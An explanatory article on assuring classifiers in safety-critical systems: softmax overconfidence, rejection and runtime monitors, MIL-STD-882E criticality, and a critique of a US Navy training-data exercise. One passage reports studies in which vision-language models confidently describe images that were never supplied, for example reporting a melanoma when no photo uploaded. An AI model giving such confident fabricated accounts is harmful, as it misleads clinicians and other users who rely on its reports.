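# Classifiers in safety-critical functions: how they behave on corrupted, missing or unfamiliar inputs, and how that behaviour is assured

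## The classifier, its function and the ways its inputs go wrong

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label an X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a radar track "airliner", "fighter" or "bird". Most classifiers today learn to do this from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, lists medical imaging, self-driving vehicles, avionics and drones among the areas where engineers now use such models. In some of these areas, a wrong answer can kill someone. Developers usually test a classifier on inputs that resemble its training data, but in service sensors fail, lenses get dirty, communication links drop messages, and objects appear that were not in the training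 data. Assuring a classifier's safety largely means establishing how it behaves in these conditions.

### From attributes to a decision

The pieces of information that a classifier uses are its attributes. An attribute may be a sensor reading, such as speed or altitude, or a visible feature in an image, such as the shape of an ear. From the attributes the model computes one raw score for each class. A function called softmax then usually converts the raw scores into numbers that look like probabilities. With $K$ classes and raw scores $o_1, \dots, o_K$, the probability of class $j$ for an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

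$$p(y=j \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(o_i)}$$

and the decision is the class with the largest value.

Suppose a model that learned only cats and dogs computes raw scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" from a photograph. Softmax converts these scores to a probability of 88% for "cat". If the photograph shows a cactus and the scores are −6 and −8, softmax still gives 88% for "cat", because it uses only the difference between the scores and so doesn't register that neither class fits. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces this to a closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes, so the probabilities must sum to one. The cactus comes from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), which also describes the opposite case, where a picture of both a cat and a dog may get 50% for each. This looks like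 indecision even if the evidence for both animals is strong.

In practice, classifiers can also assign high probabilities to meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier that got only 1.69% of ordinary test images wrong. On the noise, the average probability of the classifier's top choice was 91%.

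A classifier returns a label for any input unless engineers add a threshold or a runtime monitor. A threshold is the minimum score a class must reach before the classifier returns it as the label. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), a US Navy engineer's guidance for buyers of such systems, describes a cat-and-dog model that receives a picture of a coffee cup. Neither class reaches its threshold, so the input stays undetermined. This works only if the model gives coffee cups low scores. A threshold of 90% would stop the cactus above but let the average noise image through. Scores can still help separate real inputs from noise. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared real digits with noise images, the real digit had the higher probability in about 90% of pairs. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the inputs or outputs in use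 and withholds doubtful answers.

Vision-language models, which are much larger, have the same weakness. They answer written questions about images and can do many of the recognition jobs that once needed a purpose-built classifier. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave the leading models of late 2025 visual questions from 20 categories without the images. Averaged over the categories, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time. A model can therefore report a melanoma when a skin photograph has failed to upload.

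Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute the problem to training data that contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in training corrects the model's response to one. A model that ignores the image can also score nearly as well as one that uses it. They prove that the difference in training loss between the best model of each kind equals $I(A;V \mid Q)$, the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. This quantity is close to zero when the question alone is enough to determine the answer. Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy, on average, when the images were withheld. A high score on intact inputs is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when the image is missing.

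### When a wrong label is an accident

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure or incorrect operation will directly result in a mishap of catastrophic or critical severity. A catastrophic mishap involves death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental harm or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical mishaps include those involving permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million.

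Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, describe a fictional robot that carries a hazardous package through a city to a particular person. An image-recognition model guides the last stretch, and other people on the street look much like the recipient. Handing the package to one of them counts as a catastrophic mishap, so the recognition step is safety-critical, whereas the same model would not be if it were used to sort holiday photographs.

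The National Academies' committee notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards aim at failure rates below $10^{-9}$ for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since the first figure counts errors per image and engineers usually state the second per hour of operation, but no plausible conversion closes the gap. The committee considers it essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone, so other parts of the system have to make up the difference.

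### Five ways an input can go wrong

At any moment the inputs are in some condition: each attribute is present, absent or damaged. Nagy separates two kinds of absence.

Data is missing when an expected attribute does not arrive because a sensor, a communication link or a person failed. In Nagy's example, a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, and the system rejects the value as absurd and blanks the speed field.

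Data is sparse when an attribute is absent even though all the equipment works, as when a working radar returns no blips because no target is in range. Nagy records sparse data as a zero and missing data as a blank. Software can easily erase this distinction by converting blanks to zeros before the data reaches the classifier, so that a broken radar gives the same input as a working one with no target in range.

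A corrupted input arrives damaged, and the usual example is a blurred image. The ship's speed of 1,000 knots was also a corrupted input until a plausibility check turned it into missing data. The check caught it only because that speed is impossible, and would have accepted a false reading of 20 knots. Ahmed and colleagues worry about the equivalent in images, such as a scan that the hospital's system files under the wrong patient. The scan is flawless but wrong for that patient. After they trained models to decline to answer, the remaining errors were concentrated on wrong images of the right kind.

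Familiar inputs can also become more or less common. A classifier that is right on 99% of clear-weather images and 80% of foggy ones is right about 98% of the time if 5% of images are foggy. On a coast where half of them are foggy, its success rate falls to 89.5%, although the model has not changed and no image is of a new kind. When a classifier is moved in practice, this problem tends to occur alongside others. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training data and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. The drop could come from a different mix of patients, from different images, or from both.

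An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that the training data did not represent, like the cactus or the coffee cup. Formally, the chance of drawing such an input as a training example is close to zero. This definition is hard to apply. The National Academies' committee points out that camera and radar data have so many dimensions that, measured pixel by pixel, all inputs, including ordinary ones, are far from each other. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose, so nobody can say exactly what it covers.

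These problems differ in whether an engineer can list them in advance. An engineer can list every pattern of missing attributes. A classifier with 17 attributes, the number in the Navy exercise behind Nagy's guidance, has $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ patterns of present and absent attributes, many of which will never occur. An engineer can also list types of corruption, such as blur, noise or a frozen reading, and test each at several strengths, though the list will have gaps. A change in how often each group of inputs occurs requires no new test inputs if the developer already knows the success rate for each group and can find out the new proportions.

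OOD inputs have no such list. A tester can try cacti and coffee cups, but passing those tests gives no firm basis for predicting how the classifier will respond to the next unfamiliar input. Nagy classes OOD inputs as "unknown-unknowns" and concludes that nobody can predict a model's behaviour on them, so nobody should trust it. Nagy is right about the limits of a test list, but the general conclusion is too strong, since a monitor may well catch many of these inputs.

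### Ideas from reliability engineering

Reliability engineering tries to ensure that a product performs as intended, without failure and within specified limits. Saria and Subbaswamy argued in 2019 that machine learning had no comparable framework for reasoning about failures, and proposed borrowing three of the discipline's principles: prevent failures, identify them when they occur, and repair what caused them. Some of the discipline's working concepts also apply to classifiers.

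Many safety functions act only when needed. For a fire alarm, a demand is a fire, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the alarm does not work at the next fire. For a classifier, every input is a demand, and the equivalent probability is the chance that it misclassifies the next input. That chance depends on which inputs are likely to come next, so it can differ between uses of the same classifier.

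Severity is the size of the harm. MIL-STD-882E defines risk as a combination of severity and probability, and it rates a catastrophic mishap as a medium risk even when the probability is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Two misclassifications that count equally in an error rate can therefore be rated very differently in a risk assessment.

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, such as using radar and lidar (ranging by laser) alongside a camera. *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions* (2020) analyses a system of three fire detectors with two-out-of-three voting. The system misses a fire only if at least two detectors miss it. If each detector independently misses 1 fire in 100, the system misses about 3 in 10,000.

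The assumption that the detectors fail independently is the weak point. A common-cause failure is a single event that makes several components fail at once. If heavy dust makes all three detectors miss 1 fire in 1,000, the system's miss rate more than quadruples, and a fourth detector in the same room would not help. Classifiers are prone to common-cause failures because two models trained on the same photographs will probably have trouble with the same unfamiliar object, however different their designs.

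A safe fallback is what the system does when it cannot trust a component. *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of NC State University course slides, distinguishes stopping (fail-stop), moving to a safe state and then stopping (fail-safe), and carrying on in a possibly degraded mode (fail-operate), which is much harder. Stopping is an option for a delivery robot but not for an aircraft in flight. In the medical triage system described in *KinyaMed* (2026), if the model cannot classify a case or takes too long, the software returns an error telling staff to triage by hand and adds nothing to the queue. An earlier version fell back on keyword matching, which sent most of the critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message. That is worse than having no classifier, because nobody re-examines a patient whom the system has already sorted.

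### Correct, wrong and rejected

A classifier with a fallback has three possible outcomes for each input. It can return the correct class, return a wrong one, or reject the input and hand over. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, argue that a safety-critical function should ideally have only the first and the last, because the surrounding system can easily notice a missing answer and react, while a wrong answer looks like any other. The success rate, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right, does not separate the two kinds of shortfall. Consider three invented systems, each facing the same 1,000 inputs:

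| System | Correct | Wrong | Rejected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no monitor | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| B: system A plus a monitor | 930 | 10 | 60 | 93% |
| C: a weaker model, no monitor | 930 | 70 | 0 | 93% |

A has the highest success rate, and B and C are equal. But B makes a fifth as many errors as A and a seventh as many as C. The monitor in B withheld 40 answers that would have been wrong and 20 that would have been right. A monitor can turn errors into rejections, but it can never raise the success rate over all inputs, as Zoppi and colleagues note, because it only removes answers.

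*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposed reporting separate measures for this reason. One is accuracy on the accepted inputs, which for B is 930 out of 940, or 98.9%. Another is the share of all decisions that are correct, counting the rejection of a would-be error as correct, which for B is 970 out of 1,000. A third measures how well the rejections concentrate on errors. In B, 40 of the 60 rejected inputs would have been misclassified, compared with 50 of all 1,000 inputs.

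None of these figures is enough on its own, because a monitor that rejects everything makes no errors but is useless. Real monitors and training methods also reject some inputs they should have answered. Ahmed and colleagues trained vision-language models to decline, which cut the rate of unsupported answers on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. In four training runs of one model, the share of valid images it then wrongly declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

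A single success rate can also hide which inputs the classifier gets wrong. Nagy asks developers to rank attributes as primary, secondary or tertiary by their importance to the function. Suppose 900 of system A's 1,000 inputs include the primary attributes and 100 lack them. An overall success rate of 95% could mean 891 correct answers in the first group (99%) and 59 in the second (59%). If the main sensor fails and the primary attributes are missing, the relevant rate is 59%.

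Under Nagy's guidance, buyers ask how the developer can assure correct answers when the inputs fail, and how the developer should break down the success rate, from inputs with the primary attributes to inputs with only the tertiary ones. Each kind of evidence addresses a different part of these questions. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, a test covers the conditions that someone thought to include, and a field record covers the inputs received in use.

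## A US Navy development exercise that ranked a classifier's inputs

Nagy's questions for buyers came from a mock procurement. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies US Navy weapons as safe, funded two years of research into how its reviewers should assess learned functions. Bruce Nagy, a research engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, and his colleagues invented a programme and developed it as if the Navy were buying it, with requirements, architecture diagrams, interface definitions and code. In *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, Nagy (2021) calls this a sandbox, where the team could make deliberate mistakes and try out ways of measuring training data.

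### The robots and their mission planner

In the exercise's scenario, two robots ride on pickup trucks to a drop-off point, walk the rest of the way and hand packages to one recipient. They have to arrive together, because the recipient will not wait for the second package and the second robot might then give it to someone else. The team ranked the inputs of a classifier in the mission-planning software, rather than those of the more obvious safety-critical classifier, the image-recognition model that picks out the recipient. As Nagy and Sivapragasam describe it, the planning classifier uses 17 attributes to assign a situation to one of five classes, which are the stages of a delivery: loading the trucks (LT), driving to the drop-off point (MT), unloading the robots (UT), walking to the destination (MR) and delivering the packages (DP). The planner then selects a matching "meta-model", a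 set of statistics from simulations.

The team had no real deliveries to learn from, so it ran 15,000 simulations. A random generator chose which attributes each simulation contained, to imitate sensors, communication links and people that fail or have nothing to report. The simulations recorded missing and sparse data differently, but the sandbox software filtered out both, so the classifier received no value in either case.

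The implementation was still under way when the team published its first papers in May 2021. The exercise therefore produced proposed checks and measurements of the simulated training data, but not a tested classifier.

### How autonomy and severity set the amount of checking

In MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard, a "level of rigor" is the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence in a software function. To determine it, analysts list the system's functions and grade the worst mishap each could cause on a four-point severity scale. They then place the software in one of five control categories. Category 1 software acts autonomously, and software in higher-numbered categories has less influence over safety. Severity and category together give a software criticality index, which determines the analysis and verification tasks,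 with an index of 1 requiring the most work.

Nagy and Sivapragasam explain that if a failure could be catastrophic, autonomous and semi-autonomous software (categories 1 and 2) gets an index of 1. Category 3, in which redundant safeguards back up the software, gets an index of 2. Software that controls safety-significant hardware or supplies safety-critical information gets an index of 2 at best. A robot that recognises its recipient and hands over a hazardous package with no further check would get an index of 1.

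At that level developers must also analyse the code. One method, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a branching statement can change the outcome on its own. If the rule is "release the package if the robot is at the address and the recipient has confirmed", testers must show that each condition can block the release by itself. A neural network contains few such rules. Its code runs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, and its behaviour depends on the numbers it learned in training, so testers could exercise every branch and learn almost nothing about whom the robot will recognise.

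Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that developers probably could not complete all the top-level tasks for a learned function. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point to a more basic problem. Verification compares what software does with a specification of what it should do, and nobody writes one for a learned classifier, which has only a data set and a training objective.

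*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018), the guide to the standard's software tasks, does allow a programme to tailor the tasks if buyer and developer both approve. A programme could therefore replace code analysis with something that suits learned functions better, but in 2021 there was no agreed replacement.

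Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, propose adding human control so that the function gets a lower criticality rating and no longer needs the code check. Their interface for the delivery robots lets a user steer manually, check the recipient on a screen, cancel the delivery or switch from the learned recogniser to a conventional method.

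Kroll and Berzins give good reasons to doubt that a lower rating means a lower risk. People often supervise automated systems badly because they come to depend on the automation, tire of alarms or lose their skills through lack of practice. A user who approves almost every recipient the robot proposes adds little safety. A reviewer would need to know how often users catch a wrong recipient to judge whether the rating is deserved. Nagy and Miller's method cannot supply that figure, since it relies on analysts' subjective judgements of how well person and machine can support each other.

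### What has happened to the standard since

The 2012 edition of the standard is still in use and covers AI in principle. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for acquisition staff, includes AI and autonomous weapons among the sources of hazards that programmes must assess. But *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) points out that the standard gives no guidance on how to assess them. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, and its cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, but the index was unfinished.

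In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing from the Pentagon's engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) report that the department amended the standard of that name in September 2023 to deal with harm to civilians. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet recommended whether to revise it, cancel it or replace parts of it with non-government standards. The Department of the Air Force's supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) still referred to the 2012 edition on 1 May 2026.

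Guidance on AI has meanwhile appeared outside the standard. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presented work by the Army's aviation and missile safety office on certifying such software. A guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems followed in February 2025, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. Nagy's own tasks seem not to have changed between March 2022 and October 2023, when Green cited the March 2022 version.

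### Fourteen tasks

Nagy's replacement for code analysis is a list of 14 tasks, spread over five stages of development from requirements to testing. Nagy set them out in slides for a 2022 acquisition symposium. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Tasks | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Decide whether the function counts as AI, then justify using AI and giving it that much autonomy |
| 4, 7, 14 | Answer set questions about development, data generation and the choice of algorithm |
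| 5, 6 | Measure the training data with an alignment test and a matrix of ratios |
| 8 | Set aside test data that the developer has not seen |
| 9 | Fill in tables for missing and sparse data |
| 10–12 | Analyse errors, the effect of thresholds, and the balance between underfitting and overfitting |
| 13 | Analyse hazards in the subsystem that contains the classifier |

Under task 1, a function counts as AI if its developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of a larger population. This leads to the sensible question, in task 2, of why developers would not write ordinary code if the training data contain every case the function will ever meet.

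Task 13 deals with corrupted inputs. For every interface that feeds the classifier, Nagy and Sivapragasam have analysts ask whether a corrupted message would call for extra training data, and whether anyone could find or generate enough realistic examples of the corruption.

The slides link the tasks to five levels of confidence. A developer who performs all 14 tasks across all five stages reaches "highly confident", and one who performs only tasks 1 to 4 reaches "minimally confident" without testing anything. The levels depend only on which tasks are done, so a developer could complete every task, record a poor success rate and still reach the top level. Levels of rigour for ordinary software have the same limitation.

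The first nine tasks make up an "AI Development Plan", which a buyer can list as a deliverable in the contract. Tasks 5, 6 and 9 contain Nagy's main ideas about attribute priority.

### The Training Set Alignment Test

The alignment test compares two rankings of the attributes for each class. Before any training data exist, experts or a designed experiment rank the attributes by their importance in operation. The most important attribute gets grade $m$, the next gets $m-1$, and so on. Once the data exist, the developer ranks the attributes again on the same scale, this time by how often they occur in the training set. Nagy reasons that a model learns best the attributes that occur most often in its training data. For example, if few of the images used to train a face recogniser show variations in noses, the model will handle unusual noses badly.

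Nagy describes the score as a weighted calculation similar to a matched filter. In signal processing, a matched filter measures how well a signal fits a known pattern by multiplying the two point by point and adding up the products. A formula reconstructed from this description is

$$\alpha = 100\% \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the grade of attribute $i$ by importance and $b_i$ its grade by frequency, or zero if it is not among the $n$ most frequent. A perfect match scores 100%. The 2021 paper advises rejecting anything below 50%, and Nagy suggested in the 2022 guidance that a score above 50% or even 75% might be a reasonable expectation.

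Suppose five attributes have importance grades of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their ranks in the training set run the opposite way, from 1 to 5. The products add up to 5 + 8 + 9 + 8 + 5 = 35, and the squares of the importance grades add up to 55. The score is 35/55, or 64%, which is a pass even though the order is the worst possible.

This is not a quirk of the small example. For $n$ attributes graded from 1 to $n$, a complete reversal scores

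$$\frac{n+2}{2n+1}$$

which is always more than one half. A random order scores far more on average:

| Attributes graded | Reversed order | Average random order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 82% |
| 10 | 57% | 79% |
| 17 | 54% | 77% |

If the formula is right, a training set can fall below the 50% threshold only if at least one required attribute is not among its most frequent ones, so having the right attributes in the wrong order is never enough to fail. With ten attributes, even a 75% threshold would pass about two-thirds of random orders. Starting the grades higher makes the test weaker still. Five attributes graded from 10 down to 6 score 94% when their order is reversed.

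The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nagy reported a score of 80% for the LT class in 2021, and 8.3 out of 10 in the 2022 example. LT uses ten attributes, and more than a quarter of random orders of ten attributes would score at least 83%. But a training set could also score 83% if it matched the required ranking perfectly except that the attribute graded 8 was not among the ten most frequent. A developer could fix that one gap, whereas a random order is wrong almost throughout. Printing the two rankings side by side, as Nagy's bar charts do, is more informative than the score. An ordinary rank correlation would also be better, because it is zero on average for a random order and negative for a reversed one.

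Deciding what to count is also difficult. Nagy warns against counting the two corners of a smiling mouth as separate attributes, since they move together. Software can do the counting for the mission planner, where each attribute is a separate field, but for images someone has to label, rank and count the features in each training picture.

### Two meanings of priority

The alignment test assumes that important attributes should be frequent in the training data. Elsewhere in the 2022 guidance, Nagy defines the primary, secondary and tertiary groups by how often the classifier is likely to receive them in operation, and this expected frequency can conflict with importance.

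Suppose the recipient of the package wears a badge with a unique number, but the robot's camera can see it on only one approach in ten. The badge is a primary attribute by importance, because it identifies the recipient whenever it is visible, but a tertiary one by expected frequency. A developer who wants a high alignment score would add pictures of the badge until it was among the most frequent attributes in the training set. This would make the training data less realistic, contrary to what Nagy wants, and the classifier might come to depend on something that is usually absent in use.

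The choice also affects how a buyer reads the results. If the attributes are grouped by importance, a low success rate without the primary ones is expected, and the buyer needs to know how often those will be missing. If they are grouped by frequency, the primary attributes are usually present by definition but may not matter most. Developers should therefore state importance and expected availability separately. Better methods for setting priorities exist, but Nagy's papers do not use them.

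### Ratios and coloured zones

The second measurement, which Nagy calls StAR-n (Source to Attribute Ratios, for $n$ priority groups), concerns the quantity of training data. For each class the developer calculates two ratios:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{number of primary attributes}}{\text{number of all attributes}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{number of primary instances}}{\text{number of all instances}}$$

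An instance is one training example. In the sandbox, LT had five primary and five secondary attributes, so its $\sigma$ was 0.5. If 2,000 of 3,000 LT examples were primary instances (an invented figure), $\delta$ would be 0.67. The developer plots $\sigma$ and $\delta$ on a ten-by-ten grid. The project has already coloured each cell green, yellow or red to reflect what it expects in operation.

The colour determines how much evidence the developer must provide. In the green zone, the developer must show the training data, the success rates and the alignment score. In yellow, the developer must also justify why the classifier can still handle unexpected events. In red, the developer must also explain how something or someone will supervise the classifier when such events occur. Two of the sandbox's classes fell in green, two in yellow and one in red.

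Linking weak training data to a demand for supervision is a good idea, but the position on the grid is easy to manipulate. If a developer relabels a secondary attribute as primary, $\sigma$ rises without any change to the data. Nagy also leaves unclear whether a primary instance must have only primary attributes or just a majority of them. And each project draws its own zones, so the same result may be green in one programme and red in another.

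Nagy adds three guidelines. Primary instances should outnumber secondary ones, perhaps by two to one, and secondary should outnumber tertiary. Every combination of groups should occur in the training data. A group with less than about 5% of the attributes should probably be merged into another.

The guideline that every combination should occur is the most useful. In Nagy's example, the tertiary group has as many attributes as each of the others, but the simulation omits it. A simple count of the training data would reveal the omission, but testing on held-out simulations would not, because the test data would have the same gap. The guideline that primary instances should dominate is more doubtful, because it leaves the classifier with the fewest examples of the conditions in which it is likely to do worst.

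### How many combinations are there?

Nagy's main argument for setting priorities is that nobody can generate enough data for every combination of inputs. The 2021 paper gives the number of combinations in the sandbox as 9,580, counting only whether each attribute is present, but this figure is much too high.

The totals for the five classes add up to 9,435, not 9,580. Each total also includes the attribute counts from its row of the table. For LT, the listed combinations come to 801, but the published total is 821 because it includes the 5 primary attributes, the 5 secondary attributes and their sum, 10.

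The larger error is that the method counts the same combination many times. The figures fit a procedure that builds combinations with as many attributes as the class has primary ones. It keeps at least two primary attributes and fills the remaining places from all the others, including the primary attributes it did not keep. For LT, it first keeps two of the five primary attributes and fills three places from the remaining eight, which gives a count of $10 \times 56 = 560$. It then repeats this with three, four and five primary attributes kept. The combination of all five is counted in every round, 26 times in all.

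Counting each combination once gives a very different result:

| Class | Primary attributes | Secondary attributes | Published total | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT | 5 | 5 | 821 | 226 |
| MT | 6 | 5 | 3,384 | 456 |
| UT | 5 | 6 | 1,178 | 381 |
| MR | 6 | 4 | 2,026 | 210 |
| DP | 6 | 4 | 2,026 | 210 |
| Sum | | | 9,435 | 1,483 |

The figure of 1,483 depends on this reading of the procedure, but the published total is too high on any reading. Three classes use 10 attributes and two use 11, so even if any combination of attributes could be present or absent, there would be only $3 \times 2^{10} + 2 \times 2^{11} = 7{,}168$ patterns.

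The correction weakens the argument for leaving combinations out. The team's 15,000 simulations would cover 1,483 combinations about ten times each. Nagy suggests at least 50 variations in attribute values for each scenario, which would take about 74,000 simulations, about five times as many as the team ran. That is a modest amount of computing for a mission planner. A developer could test every pattern of absent attributes in a system of this size, and a buyer could reasonably ask for it. Nagy is right that attributes such as speed and altitude have unlimited possible values, so nobody can test them all.

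### A success rate for each mix

The missing-and-sparse-data tables turn these ideas into requirements. Each classifier has four tables, and each table has two versions, one with the required figures and one with the figures the developer achieves. The first table sets the number of data sources and of primary, secondary and tertiary attributes for each class. The second sets each group's share of the training instances. The third sets success rates, and the fourth is used to check that the classes have roughly equal amounts of data. The project also sets a tolerance for each figure.

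The table of success rates is Nagy's answer to the question of how to break down a classifier's results. In 2021 Nagy and Sivapragasam simply asked whether the primary, secondary and tertiary attributes determine the success rate. The later guidance has the developer state a required rate for each mix of groups and then measure it on test data. Here is how part of such a table might look for one class, with invented figures and a tolerance of three percentage points:

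| Attributes present | Required | Correct / tested | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 97% | 392 / 400 | 98% | Pass |
| Primary and secondary, mostly primary | 95% | 288 / 300 | 96% | Pass |
| Primary and tertiary, mostly primary | 93% | 141 / 150 | 94% | Pass |
| Primary and secondary, mostly secondary | 88% | 68 / 80 | 85% | Pass, within tolerance |
| Secondary only | 80% | 37 / 50 | 74% | Fail |
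| Secondary and tertiary, mostly secondary | 70% | 12 / 20 | 60% | Fail |

The two failures are not visible in the overall success rate of 93.8%. With the table, the buyer can ask for more training data for the last two rows, or for a monitor that rejects inputs without primary attributes.

The last row also shows that a figure may be based on very little data. With 12 correct answers out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the test cannot establish whether the classifier meets the 70% requirement. If testers draw their data at random, as Nagy recommends, rare mixes will tend to have small samples. A buyer should therefore specify a minimum number of tests for each row.

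Each row also combines conditions that may have little in common. On the count above, the "mostly primary" mixes for LT include 125 combinations of five attributes, some without the most valuable primary attribute and others without the least valuable. If one sensor matters far more than the rest, its failure should have a separate row.

The most serious omission is that the table has no column for rejected inputs, although the guidance allows a classifier to leave an input undetermined. A success rate of 60% could mean that the robot hands the package to the wrong person in the other 40% of cases, or that it stops and asks for help in all of them. Separate columns for wrong and rejected answers would show the difference with little extra work.

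Nagy discusses a related problem in security. A phone that fails to recognise its owner wearing a headband is annoying, but the same strictness keeps other people out. Training a model to cope with more variation may make it easier to fool. Similarly, a classifier trained to use secondary and tertiary attributes when inputs are missing may answer when it should decline.

### What the exercise contributes

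Nagy's papers of 2021 and 2022 report no measured success rate for any priority group, and their example tables contain letters in place of numbers. The sandbox had no tertiary attributes, because the team judged them unnecessary, so that part of the scheme was not tested. Nagy writes that the sandbox "proved that quality and quantity of training data can be assessed". The team showed that a developer can calculate the scores, but not that a classifier trained on data with better scores makes fewer errors when inputs are missing. It could have tested this by training the same classifier on several data sets with high and low scores and comparing the success rates on one set of tests with missing attributes. With 15,000 simulations and simple algorithms, that experiment would have taken little effort.

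The exercise is more valuable as a way of writing contracts. Without something like the table of success rates, a developer can deliver a classifier with a high overall score and no information about what happens when a sensor fails. The table requires the buyer and developer to agree on acceptable figures before the training data exist, when changes are cheapest, and to decide how often they expect inputs to be absent. Nagy insists that the requirements should state this ratio rather than leave it to the developer or to chance.

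The guidance on test data is also sound. An independent group should hold data that the developer has never seen, and if real data are scarce, Nagy would consider reserving all of them for testing. Real test data matter most for a classifier trained on simulations, because simulated test data share the simulator's mistakes. Even real test data have limits. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in the field is necessarily lower than test estimates, because a finite data set cannot include everything that happens there.

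Nagy also asks developers to keep versions of both data and models, partly because an undocumented interface change can cause some of the classifier's input attributes to arrive as missing even though every sensor works. This fault is easy to overlook, but a developer who has already measured the success rate without those attributes will at least know how far it can fall.

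## What theory can guarantee when inputs are missing or unfamiliar

Some success rates required by a table such as Nagy's may be impossible to achieve. If the remaining attributes do not contain enough information to tell the classes apart, no amount of training will bring a classifier up to the required rate. Theory can establish the highest achievable rate when attributes are missing. Its guarantees for unfamiliar inputs are weaker, and each depends on assumptions that a developer often cannot check.

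### The best possible classifier for each pattern

Write $M$ for the pattern of missing attributes and $X_{\text{obs}}$ for the values that did arrive. The best possible classifier picks the most probable class given both:

$$h^*(x_{\text{obs}}, m) = \arg\max_{y} \; P(Y = y \mid X_{\text{obs}} = x_{\text{obs}},\, M = m)$$

Each of $d$ attributes is either present or missing, so there are $2^d$ possible patterns of missing values. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues point out in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) that each pattern is a separate prediction problem to learn.

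Suppose a classifier has to label radar tracks as fighters or airliners from two attributes, speed (primary) and altitude (secondary). Here are the counts for 1,000 invented tracks:

| | Fast, low | Fast, high | Slow, low | Slow, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 336 | 144 | 14 | 6 |
| Airliners | 6 | 14 | 144 | 336 |

With two attributes there are four patterns, and each has its own best rule:

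| Attributes present | Best rule | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and altitude | Fast means fighter, slow means airliner | 96% |
| Speed only | The same | 96% |
| Altitude only | Low means fighter, high means airliner | 70% |
| Neither | Guess | 50% |

Without the speed, a classifier can't tell the 350 low fighters from the 150 low airliners. Calling every low track a fighter gets the 150 airliners wrong, and calling every one an airliner gets the 350 fighters wrong. The high tracks have the same split with the classes reversed, so accuracy can't exceed 70%, even with a bigger network or more training data. A buyer who requires 80% in that row has to pay for a second speed sensor or accept that the classifier will reject many of these tracks.

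A classifier can also do worse than its available inputs allow. Altitude never changes the best answer while speed is present, so a model trained only on complete tracks can ignore altitude and still score 96%. When the speed sensor fails, that model can only guess, and its accuracy drops to 50%. Training on tracks without speed would raise this to 70%, but the other 26 points can't be recovered until the sensor is repaired.

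### Filling in values or training on the patterns

The usual way to handle a missing value is imputation, which is to fill in a plausible value and then run the classifier as normal. Its success depends on whether the model can still distinguish filled-in values from real ones.

Suppose that half the training tracks lack a speed and the software records each blank as "slow". Fighters now outnumber airliners among the tracks recorded as "slow, low", so the model does best by labelling them all fighters. The imputation therefore reduces the model's success rate even on tracks with a working speed sensor, from 96% to 83%.

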